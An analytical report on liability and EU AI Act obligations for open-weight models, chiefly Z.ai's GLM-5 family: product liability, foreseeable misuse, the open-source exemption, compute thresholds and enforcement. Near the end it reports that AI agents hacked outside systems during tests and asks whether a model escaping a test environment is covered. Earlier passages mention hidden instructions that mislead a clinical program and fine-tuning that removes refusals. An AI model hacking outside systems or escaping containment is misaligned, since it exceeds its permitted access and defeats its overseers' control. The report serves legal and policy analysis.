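| Z.ai | Product liability under the old rules, or negligence | Whether weights are a product, and what care Z.ai owed to strangers |

The patient can most easily claim against the software maker, because it is the program's manufacturer and the patient does not have to prove that it was careless. A program that supports treatment decisions will probably also count as a medical device. If it breaks the safety rules for such devices, and those rules are meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court must presume that the program is defective.

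To judge whether the company that fine-tuned the model is responsible, Hacker and Holweg propose running the original and the modified model on the same input and checking which of them produces the error. Suppose the modified model leaves out the allergy in 60 of 1,000 runs. If the original does so in 2, then 58 of the 60 omissions, or about 97%, come from the fine-tuning, and the case against the company is strong. If the original does so in 40, the fine-tuning accounts for only a third of the omissions, and nobody can tell whether this patient's summary was one of them. It is unclear whether a court would accept such statistics. Where both developers contributed to the harm, Hacker and Holweg would let the patient claim from both.

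Open weights make the comparison easier. Hacker and Holweg would like a repository of unmodified models for this purpose, and anyone can already download the original GLM-5.1. But the comparison also requires the exact record, instructions and settings that produced the summary, so it can't be done if nobody kept them.

The hosting company may also have contributed. Some hosts accept shorter inputs than the developer does, as Nvidia does with GLM-5.1. If the host in this example has such a limit and silently cuts off the oldest pages of a long record, the allergy may never have reached the model. The patient could then argue that the host was negligent. The host might also be strictly liable, because a digital service can count as a component if the product cannot work without it. If the host had clearly announced its limit, sending longer records would be the software maker's mistake.

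Because the clinic did not make the program, the patient would have to show that the clinic's staff fell below professional standards. IAPP's *AI as product vs AI as service* explains that claimants have to prove such failures under national law, and that they may struggle when the harm comes from how someone used a system rather than from the system itself. But here, a doctor who could easily have asked about allergies will find it hard to blame the software. The clinic's position would change if it had fine-tuned the model itself, because people who develop a product for their own use can also be manufacturers.

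Z.ai is the least likely to pay. It is in China, it published the weights before the new rules applied, and it offered a general-purpose model without presenting it as fit for medical use. The patient also does not need to claim against Z.ai, because anyone liable under the directive can be required to pay the full amount and then try to recover a share from the others. The software maker would find it difficult to recover a share. The MIT disclaimer may block a claim against Z.ai, although the directive provides for such waivers only in favour of small software firms. If the company that did the fine-tuning is small, it may have a waiver in its contract. The loss will probably stay with the software maker and its insurer.

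### Misuse that the developer foresaw

Responsibility is more controversial when someone uses a model to harm others on purpose than it was at the clinic, where everybody wanted the model to work properly. Z.ai warned of this risk before it published GLM-5.3, so it cannot claim to have been surprised. Someone who foresees serious harm, could reduce the risk with reasonable effort and goes ahead without doing so would normally share the blame.

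In both law and ordinary morality, a criminal's free and deliberate choice is often a reason to hold the criminal responsible rather than whoever supplied the means. But the supplier can also be to blame, without reducing the criminal's blame. If a man leaves a loaded gun on a park bench and a stranger uses it to rob a shop, the man is to blame for leaving the gun there, even though the robber is fully to blame for the robbery.

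The law accepts this reasoning only in part. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio judgment under which a manufacturer's failure to guard against foreseeable misuse can make the design defective. In the EU, a third party's act doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability if a defect in the product also contributed. If an outsider hides instructions in a document and so makes the clinic's program give false advice, the program's maker can still be liable to the patient. A hacker who asks GLM-5.3 for an exploit and gets one is different, because the model has done what its user wanted. The preamble to the EU law describes foreseeable use as, among other things, the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and breaking into computers is predictable but not lawful.

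Defenders of open models also compare them to ordinary tools. Makers of knives and cars know that some buyers will use them to commit crimes, but hardly anyone blames the makers. The comparison is fair for GLM-5.1, which people mostly use for ordinary work and which gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker for GLM-5.3, which can write exploits cheaply and so replaces some of the skill a criminal would otherwise need. Societies also don't treat all tools alike. Sellers of explosives have to check their buyers, which a developer that publishes weights cannot do.

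Responsibility also depends on how specific a company's knowledge of misuse is. Z.ai could predict that some people who downloaded GLM-5.3 would misuse it, but not who they would be or what they would attack. A hosting company that receives a credible complaint about a particular customer knows much more and can act on it, so it is more clearly to blame if it does nothing.

Some proposals base liability mainly on control. *Law at the Speed of AI* would hold whoever controls the failed part of an AI system liable for the failure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) assigns liability for misuse to those who deploy modified models, platforms that host unverified ones and people who cause foreseeable harm. Control is a sensible basis for liability for what happens after publication. But if it were the only basis, a developer could escape liability by publishing the weights, and would have more reason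 to do so the more dangerous the model was.

The opposite rule, under which developers pay for every crime committed with their weights, would come close to a ban. Z.ai earns nothing from most copies and cannot count them, so it could not price the risk or easily insure against it. Copying rules meant for closed models would not help either. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses making original developers prevent large-scale fine-tuning or revoke access from those who break the rules, but neither is possible once the weights are public. It is still possible to require developers to state how far others can modify a model before their changes are likely to exceed its safety margins, which the paper also discusses.

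A more workable approach is to judge the decision to publish by what the developer knew and could have done at the time. A court could ask whether the developer had tested the model with its refusals removed, taken out dangerous material where practical, given defenders time to prepare and told users about known weaknesses. Z.ai's delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights would then count in its favour, though it could still be faulted if it had not tested what an attacker could do with them.

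## The EU exemption for free and open-source models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, because people who build on a model and authorities who supervise it cannot learn enough about it from its answers alone. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of this documentation. GLM-5.1 probably qualifies for the exemption, even though it isn't open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition. But the exemption is narrower than it sounds, and Z.ai has met one of its remaining duties late and only in outline.

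### What a provider normally owes

The duties fall on the provider, the company that places a model on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's help desk, uploading weights to a public repository can count as placing them on the market, even free of charge, if it is part of a commercial activity. The Act therefore applies to Z.ai, although the company is not European and gives GLM-5.1 away.

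The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, lists four duties in its first paragraph:

1. Keep technical documentation, and give it to the authorities on request.
2. Give information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems.
3. Put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

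Article 54 adds a fifth obligation for providers outside the EU, who must appoint a representative in the EU before they place a model on the market there.

The technical documentation is the largest of these tasks. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* lists some of what it must contain, such as the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters. The documentation also has to describe how the provider trained and tested the model, on what data, and with how much computing power and energy. It is mainly for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

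The information for companies that build on the model covers what the model can and cannot do, how to integrate it, and where the training data came from. Providers have to supply this without waiting for a request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The copyright policy has to ensure that the provider recognises and respects copyright holders' opt-outs from the EU's legal exception for text and data mining. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) notes that this exception is widely thought to cover AI training.

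### What the exemption removes

Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for qualifying open-source models, and Article 54(6) lifts the duty to appoint a representative. In return, the provider has to publish some information that other providers need only give to regulators and business customers:

| Information or duty | Ordinary provider | Provider of a qualifying open-source model |
|---|---|---|
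| Weights | May keep them secret | Publishes them |
| Architecture | Describes it to the AI Office and to companies building on the model | Publishes it |
| Abilities, limits and instructions for use | Explains them to companies building on the model | Publishes them |
| Training process and test results | Documents them for the AI Office | No duty |
| Computing power and energy used | Documents them for the AI Office | No duty |
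| Origin and selection of the training data | Documents them for the AI Office and for companies building on the model | Only the public summary |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public training summary | Required | Required |
| Representative in the EU | Required if the provider is outside the EU | No duty |

Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because publishing a model reveals little about its training data or how the developer handled copyright. They must also cooperate with the authorities. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whatever their licence.

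The Act states the conditions for the exemption in one long sentence, which the European Commission (2025) interpreted in guidelines published on 18 July 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission enforces these duties and says it will follow its guidelines when it does.

The Commission does not seem to have revised the guidelines in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates for them, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026, but the rules it describes are from the final version that Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) had already compared with the draft on 1 August 2025. In May 2026, the official page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only the 2025 text. A revision since then is possible but unlikely. The Digital Omnibus, the package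 of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, did not change Article 53.

### Which licences qualify

The licence must give everyone the right to obtain the model without paying, use it, change it, and pass it on in its original or changed form. If any of these four rights is missing, the provider loses the exemption. The provider may still require users to credit it, keep the copyright notice and share their versions on the same terms.

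The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model or parts of it
- an additional licence for companies with more than a certain number of users
- separate commercial licences for specific uses

The guidelines allow a developer to verify, for safety reasons, who downloads a model, provided it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The check has limited effect because everyone who passes it must be free to upload the model elsewhere for people who would fail it.

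A licence may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These restrictions must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly single out particular users. A clause against developing biological weapons would presumably be allowed, but a ban on anything the developer finds objectionable would not. The EU's test is more lenient on this point than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose.

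The MIT licence grants all four rights, so GLM-5.1 meets the condition easily. Other well-known licences fare less well:

| Model | Condition in the licence | Likely result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | Qualifies |
| Kimi K2 | Display the model's name in very large products | Probably qualifies, as a form of attribution |
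| MiniMax M3 | No use for listed purposes | Depends on how narrow the list is |
| GLM-5.3 | Security review for sellers of model access with revenue above $10 billion | Probably fails |
| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for sellers of model access with revenue above $20 million | Fails |
| Llama 3 | Separate licence for companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Fails |

The licence for Meta's Llama 3 matches the Commission's third example almost exactly, because it does not give companies with 700 million users the same rights as everyone else. Hardly any company is that large, so most people who download the model will never notice the clause, but because of it the Act treats Meta like the provider of a closed model. Meta may still publish such a model in Europe, but it has to write both sets of documents.

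GLM-5.3 is a closer case because Z.ai could present its security review as a safety measure. But the clause restricts certain companies rather than dangerous uses, and Z.ai alone decides what the review involves, so the clause is hard to reconcile with objective criteria that don't single anyone out.

The doubt about GLM-5.3 could also affect GLM-5.1. The European Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model. If the GLM-5 models share such a run, then legally one model has been published under two licences, and the conditions for the exemption don't specify which licence counts. The sensible approach is to judge each set of weights by its own licence, because someone who downloads GLM-5.1 has every right the Act requires, whatever licence Z.ai chose for a later version.

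### Whether the published information suffices

The provider has to publish the weights, information on the architecture and information on how to use the model. GLM-5.1's published files contain the weights and describe the architecture.

The case is less clear for information on usage. Under the guidelines, this information should cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into other products. Z.ai's model card covers most of this. The model takes in and produces text, and the card reports its test scores and points to free software for running it.

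The information on the model's limitations is the weakest part. Test scores mainly show what a model can do, and Z.ai wrote no technical report for GLM-5.1 that might have discussed where the model fails. However, the guidelines set no length or format for this information. If the AI Office found the model card too thin, Z.ai could fix this by adding a page, so it is unlikely to lose the exemption over this condition.

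None of this has to include the training data, so Z.ai's silence about its sources makes no difference to this condition.

### Whether paid access counts as monetisation

The Act denies the exemption to providers who make money from the model. This rule appears in Recital 103, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the articles. The recital excludes components that a company provides "against a price or otherwise monetised", including through technical support or other services, such as those offered "through a software platform".

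Read literally, this would exclude Z.ai from the exemption, because the company sells access to GLM-5.1 by the token, which is a service related to the model, and offers the model through a platform.

The guidelines read the recital more narrowly. What matters in them is whether people have to pay in order to get or use the model:

| Business model | Does it count as monetisation? |
|---|---|
| Free for academics, but companies pay | Yes |
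| Users have to buy support or training to get access | Yes |
| Only the developer hosts the model, and it charges for access or shows advertisements | Yes |
| Users have to hand over personal data, beyond what security requires | Treated in the same way |
| The model is free, and the developer sells optional support or services | No |
| The model is free, and the developer sells a premium version with extra features | No |

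The exemption permits the way Z.ai distributes GLM-5.1. Anyone can download the model without paying or opening an account with Z.ai, and other companies also host it. For example, the Berlin firm TextCortex offers it from servers in Frankfurt, according to the firm's *GLM-5.1 EU Deployment*. Z.ai's own service is optional, for people who don't want to run the model themselves.

The narrow reading also fits the Act as a whole better. A model supplied outside any commercial activity has not been placed on the market, so its developer has no Article 53 duties to be exempted from. If any related business disqualified a developer, very few developers would benefit from the exemption. But the literal wording supports the broad reading, and a court could prefer it. Until one does, Z.ai can reasonably rely on the guidelines.

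If a court took the broad view, Z.ai would have to write the two sets of documents and appoint a representative. It would not have to withdraw GLM-5.1, and self-hosters could keep using it. A company that only uses a model already on the EU market does not have to check whether the provider has complied.

The rule on exclusive hosting temporarily creates more paperwork for a developer that withholds its weights to give defenders a head start than for a less careful one that publishes everything on the first day. GLM-5.3 could not qualify for the exemption during the roughly two weeks before its weights were public, and GLM-5.4 cannot qualify as long as Z.ai withholds its weights. The extra burden is small, since a developer could prepare the documents before the launch.

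### Z.ai's copyright policy

Z.ai's *Transparency* page links to training summaries for several of its models, including the GLM-5 family. As of 23 November 2026, the page did not link to a copyright policy.

This is not necessarily a breach. The Act requires a provider to put a policy "in place" but, unlike with the training summary, not to publish it. Z.ai may have an internal policy.

The training summary describes some of what such a policy would contain. Z.ai's web crawler, GLMBot, is designed not to bypass paywalls or passwords and to obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell crawlers what to leave alone. For data bought from other companies, Z.ai refers to "compliance commitments" by the sellers but doesn't describe them, so a newspaper couldn't tell from the summary whether the sellers respected its opt-out.

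### Z.ai's training summary

Z.ai has published the summary that the Act requires, *The Public Summary of Training Content for the GLM-5 Family* (2026). It covers GLM-5, GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and is marked version 1.0 and dated 21 August 2026. The Act already required a summary when GLM-5.1 came out in April, so Z.ai was more than four months late unless it had published an earlier one. Three days after the summary's date, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes these requests as the end of a cooperative period.

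The form is the Commission's own, and providers have to use it. The European Commission's *EU explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* makes clear that open-source providers are no exception. Z.ai filled in every part, but often in very general terms:

| What the form asks for | What Z.ai answered |
|---|---|
| A list of large public datasets | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is the only one named; the rest are kinds of data, such as "open multilingual corpora" |
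| Private datasets from third parties | Text from sellers it does not name |
| The most relevant domain names crawled | .com, .org, .net and regional endings, plus kinds of site |
| Whether it trained on users' conversations | No, but a comment says it does so where users have opted in |
| Models that generated synthetic training data | Mostly Z.ai's own, without version numbers |

The answer about domain names is nearly useless because .com, .org and .net cover much of the web. The form includes this question so that a publisher, for example, can find out whether a developer has crawled its site. The two statements about users' conversations are hard to reconcile. The summary also gives June 2026 as the latest date of data collection for the whole family, although GLM-5.1 was released in April. Readers therefore can't tell which data went into which model.

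The Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary. The AI Office decides whether this one meets that standard, but it adds little to the list of data types in the GLM-5 report, and its answers about datasets and domain names probably don't give all the information requested in the form. Such a shortfall would breach the Act even if GLM-5.1 qualifies for the exemption.

The summary lists the provider as Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd., a company with a Singaporean legal form, and the authorised representative as "N/A". A provider from outside the EU can omit the representative only if it is exempt, so Z.ai apparently considers all four models exempt, including GLM-5.3. If the licence of GLM-5.3 fails the test, Z.ai needs a representative for that model.

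### The separate exception for AI systems

Article 2(12) contains a separate open-source exception for AI systems, which people easily confuse with the one for models. Under the Act, a model such as GLM-5.1 is only a component, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds others, such as a user interface.

For systems, the exception is broader in one respect, because a qualifying system falls outside the Act altogether. But it has large gaps. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes the three cases in which it does not apply:

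- The system is high-risk, such as a program that ranks job applicants.
- It falls under the prohibited practices in Article 5, such as recognising employees' emotions at work.
- It has transparency duties under Article 50, for example because it talks to people or generates content.

Orrick calls the exception "surprisingly limited", and it does little for systems built on language models. If a volunteer builds a free chatbot on GLM-5.1 and publishes all of its code, the chatbot still falls under Article 50 because it interacts with people. The volunteer must design it so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The exception is more useful for programs that don't interact with people or generate content, such as one that sorts a user's photographs.

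The two exceptions also work independently. Z.ai's exemption for the model does not pass to a company that builds a recruitment tool with it. That company has to meet the full requirements for high-risk systems once they apply in December 2027, without the documentation that a closed model's provider would have to give it. It can make up for some of the missing documentation by testing the weights directly, which it could not do with a closed model. But tests do not reveal where the training data came from, and for that the company has only the public summary.

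### Reasons for the exemption

The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and that a developer that publishes the weights, architecture and instructions has already been highly transparent.

The first reason is strongest for small developers. According to the Commission, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training takes more than 10^23 FLOP, which is typical for a model with about a billion parameters. A start-up or a group of volunteers can pass that threshold, and the legal fees for technical documentation might stop them from publishing. GLM-5.1 has more than 700 billion parameters. These costs are negligible for a company that can afford to train a model of that size, and it already has most of the information in its records.

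The second reason is only partly true. Published weights help outsiders study a model, but they do not reveal how much energy the training took, which safety tests the developer ran or their results. The preamble calls such models highly transparent but allows for part of this gap by keeping two duties in place, because publication need not reveal substantial information about the training data.

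### Criticism from both sides

Some critics think the exemption is too narrow. inno3 finds that the Act's wording reveals a narrow understanding of open source in AI, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* refers to "stringent conditions". The rules on charging money are the most restrictive. Traditional open-source licences allow people to sell the software, and many projects depend on income from paid support. Under the guidelines, a small firm that makes users buy support to access its model loses the exemption. The only exception is for transactions between microenterprises, the smallest category of business. The criticism is partly fair, though a firm can keep the exemption by making the support optional.

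Others think the exemption is too generous because it rewards developers who publish weights but not data. The OSAI Index rates the openness of AI models on criteria that include data sheets, scientific papers and open licences for data and training code. The AI Act requires none of these. A developer that publishes its entire dataset gets the same relief as Z.ai, which names one public dataset, but takes a greater legal risk because copyright holders can see which of their works it used.

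Defenders can reply that a stricter test would exclude almost every capable open-weight model, including those that European companies and researchers rely on. They can add that the test would often be impossible to meet, because developers may not have the right to republish the texts they trained on. But the Act could require a description of the data as detailed as the Open Source Initiative's "data information", rather than the data itself.

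Losing the exemption would also do little harm to a developer of Z.ai's size. If Z.ai preferred to keep its data sources secret, it would have to document its training and testing for the AI Office, which must keep trade secrets confidential. The public would learn nothing more, but the regulator would know how a model that anyone in Europe can download was trained and tested. The present rule excuses even companies with the resources to write this documentation. It does so on the grounds that open models are transparent, although that transparency does not extend to their training.

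## Training compute, systemic risk and enforcement in the EU

The open-source exemption does not apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable ones. A model's classification depends mainly on its training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual estimate for GLM-5.1 is about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly two thirds of the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. But that estimate leaves out some of the training compute, and Z.ai has continued training the same family of models.

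### The three thresholds

| Training compute | Consequence | Where the rule stands |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP | The model normally counts as general-purpose | The Commission's guidelines |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | The Act presumes systemic risk | Article 51 of the AI Act |
| More than a third of the original model's compute | Whoever modified the model becomes a provider | The Commission's guidelines |

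The lowest threshold is a rule of thumb for models that generate text, speech, images or video. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. GLM-5.1's training compute is far above both the draft and final thresholds.

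The 10^25 threshold rests on a presumption that this much training compute gives a model "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but developers can calculate it before training begins.

All three thresholds appear to stand in December 2026. The Commission could rewrite its guidelines or adjust the 10^25 figure through secondary legislation, but there is no sign that it has done so. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 dealt mostly with other parts of the Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, according to the European Commission's *Commission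 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The law firm WSGR confirms that the Omnibus did not delay enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

### An estimate for GLM-5.1

For each token of training text, a model does about two operations per weight to make its prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. Multiplying these six operations by the number of weights in use and the number of tokens gives the training compute. With the figures for GLM-5, that is:

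6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Z.ai has not published a token count for GLM-5.1, so the estimate assumes the two models share their main training run. This is likely, since they have the same architecture and came out two months apart.

The estimate also counts only the 40 billion parameters active for each token. The Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but it is stated for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Applying it to all 744 billion parameters would give 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, almost 13 times the threshold, but most of those operations never took place. The Commission's more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, gives the estimate based on active parameters.

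A more serious problem is that the formula omits attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more compute per token as texts get longer. According to *GLM-5*, the main run covered 27 trillion tokens, and Z.ai then lengthened the texts from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 (for 1 trillion tokens), 128,000 (500 billion) and 200,000 (50 billion). Based on the numbers of layers and attention heads that SemiAnalysis lists, attention adds as much as 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Half of this comes from the longer texts, which make up about a twentieth of the tokens. Including attention brings the total to about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, before any later training.

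The Commission wants developers to count nearly everything that made the model more capable:

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Tests of the finished model, including simulated attacks |
| Generating private synthetic data, even if the developer discards most of it | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| The earlier training of any weights the developer starts from or merges | Training another model whose outputs the new one learns from |
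| | Experiments that only taught the developer's staff something |

Reinforcement learning is the largest unknown. The model attempts a task many times and learns from its attempts. These are a kind of private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them presumably counts. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter and learning from it takes six, so each token takes 3.2 × 10^11 FLOP in total. Before reinforcement learning is counted, GLM-5.1 was between 1.5 and 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, depending on how much compute attention added. That leaves room for roughly 5 to 10 trillion tokens. Even 5 trillion would be a sixth of the text in the main training stages, which seems a lot for two months of extra work. GLM-5.1 was therefore probably below the threshold, though not by a comfortable margin. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%,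 and adding 30% to an estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP gives 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai has published no training figures for the later models, but they may well have used more compute. The Commission treats versions from the same pretraining run as one model, so the total compute counted for that model grows with each version. GLM-5.2 accepts inputs five times as long as GLM-5.1 does, and probably needed more training on long texts. GLM-5.3 learned to find security flaws by practising, which means it generated more text during training.

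GLM-5.3's training compute could therefore be above or below 10^25 FLOP, and only Z.ai has the records to settle it. If it is above, Z.ai lost the exemption for that model, whatever its licence says. The Commission's idea of a single model, read literally, would also extend systemic-risk status back to GLM-5.1, whose weights have not changed since April. It would make more sense to apply the status only to versions that came after the threshold was crossed.

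The formula needs another correction for GLM-5.4, which runs some of its layers several times per token. The weights in those layers count each time the model uses them, so two models with the same size and training text can differ considerably in training compute.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

According to the European Commission, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For GLM-5.1, that threshold is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

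Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than the threshold. A company that trains GLM-5.1 on 10 billion tokens of its own documents, a large archive, uses 6 × 40 billion × 10 billion = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thousandth of the threshold. The company would have to train on 9.5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it.

If the modifier neither knows the original model's compute nor can estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The lower threshold, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, corresponds to about 140 billion tokens of training for a model like GLM-5.1. A specialist firm could conceivably use that many, so modifiers benefit when a developer publishes its token count.

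A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties. A modifier can also turn a model without systemic risk into one with it, because the compute used to train the original counts towards the total. Adding a little over 3 × 10^24 FLOP to GLM-5.1 would be enough, even by the simple formula.

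The rule works well for the many companies that adapt a model to their own business, but badly for changes that make a model more dangerous with little compute. Fine-tuning GLM-5.1 on 305 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore filtered knowledge, would take about a 30,000th of the threshold, and removing refusals can take less. Since one third is only an indicator, the Commission could still argue that such a change significantly altered the systemic risk, but its own FAQ says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed a third. A stricter rule would make little difference to criminals, who would not file documentation anyway, though it could matter for companies that openly publish or sell versions without refusals.

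### What systemic-risk status adds

Systemic-risk status ends the open-source exemption, so the provider owes everything the exemption had lifted. It also brings five further duties:

- notify the Commission
- evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks
- assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the model's life
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders

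A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. Providers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run and, if necessary, to notify it before training ends. For an open-weight model, this gives the AI Office a chance to ask questions while the provider still has the only copy of the weights.

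A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. The provider cannot rely on safeguards to avoid the systemic-risk category, because the Commission treats them as managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. This is particularly sensible for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

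The capability level that counts as most advanced rises over time, so providers of older models can have a good case against their classification as systemic-risk models. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model from 2024. GLM-5.3 is far more capable and may have taken less than a third as much compute. Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B.

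### Designation below the threshold

Because efficient models can be very capable without reaching 10^25 FLOPs, the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria, set out in Annex XIII of the Act, include the number of parameters, the training data, test results, the model's autonomy and its reach in the EU.

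An open-weight model's reach is hard to establish. The Act presumes a large impact when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but people who download GLM-5.3 don't register, and download counts don't show which of them are businesses. A systemic-risk designation would therefore have to rest mainly on the model's capabilities.

GLM-5.3 would be a plausible candidate for designation because outside testers have confirmed its hacking ability, though it was behind the best closed models in other respects. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would be a stronger candidate because it came close to the best closed models in both hacking and general ability. Its training may also have used more than 10^25 FLOP, in which case it would not need to be designated.

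A designated provider must meet the additional duties from the moment the Commission informs it, and can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. If a provider passed 10^25 without notifying the Commission, its duties apply from the date it passed that threshold, and the Commission can fine it for failing to notify.

Designation would be most useful before a developer publishes the weights. The Commission could still act in time with GLM-5.4, but not with GLM-5.3.

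### Which safety duties a developer can meet after release

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, who write a framework explaining how they judge and limit risks, and then a report on each model. The Commission checks whether signatories keep to the Code. Providers that have not signed must show that they comply with the duties another way, for example by comparing their measures with the Code's, and can expect more questions.

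Publishing the weights affects the tasks in the safety chapter very differently:

| Task | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Possible | Possible, and outsiders can do it too |
| Reduce its risks | Filter data, train refusals, restrict access or withhold the weights | Possible on the developer's own service and in later versions |
| Monitor its use | Possible for all users | Possible on the developer's own service; elsewhere only through reports from others |
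| Report serious incidents | Possible | Possible for those the developer hears about |
| Protect the weights from theft | Possible | Pointless |

The Code partly accounts for this. It ends the duty to secure the weights once they are public, and it lists a temporary delay in publishing them as a possible safety measure. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 was such a measure.

Incident reporting is formally possible but will miss many incidents. The Commission's definition of an incident includes deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a criminal causes such harm with a self-hosted copy, Z.ai may never learn that its model was involved. It can only offer a channel for reports and follow up on those it receives.

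The Code's most demanding requirement is that safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer distributes the model. No known safeguard reliably does so once an attacker has the weights. A developer that wants to publish a model with systemic risk would therefore have to show that the risk is acceptable even if its refusals are removed, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss. The Act does not prohibit publishing such models, but a developer whose own tests show that only the refusals keep the risk acceptable can hardly publish the weights and still follow the Code.

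### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

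The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues". It also has channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so a company that builds on GLM-5.1 could complain if it finds Z.ai's training summary too vague. The AI Office also supervises Z.ai's own chatbot, because Z.ai provides both the model and the system. National authorities are responsible for most systems that others build on GLM-5.1.

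Enforcement began within weeks. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. According to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the requests are mostly about safety and copyright and are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

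In September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had hacked outside systems during tests.

In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says it is legally unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The answer will also affect how closely the AI Office can examine what open-weight developers do before release.

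The Commission did not identify the other recipients, and it has announced no action under the Act against Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Meta or Mistral. Any of them may have received a request. Their positions on the Code differ:

| Company | Signed the Code? |
|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes, in 2025 |
| Meta | Refused in 2025 |
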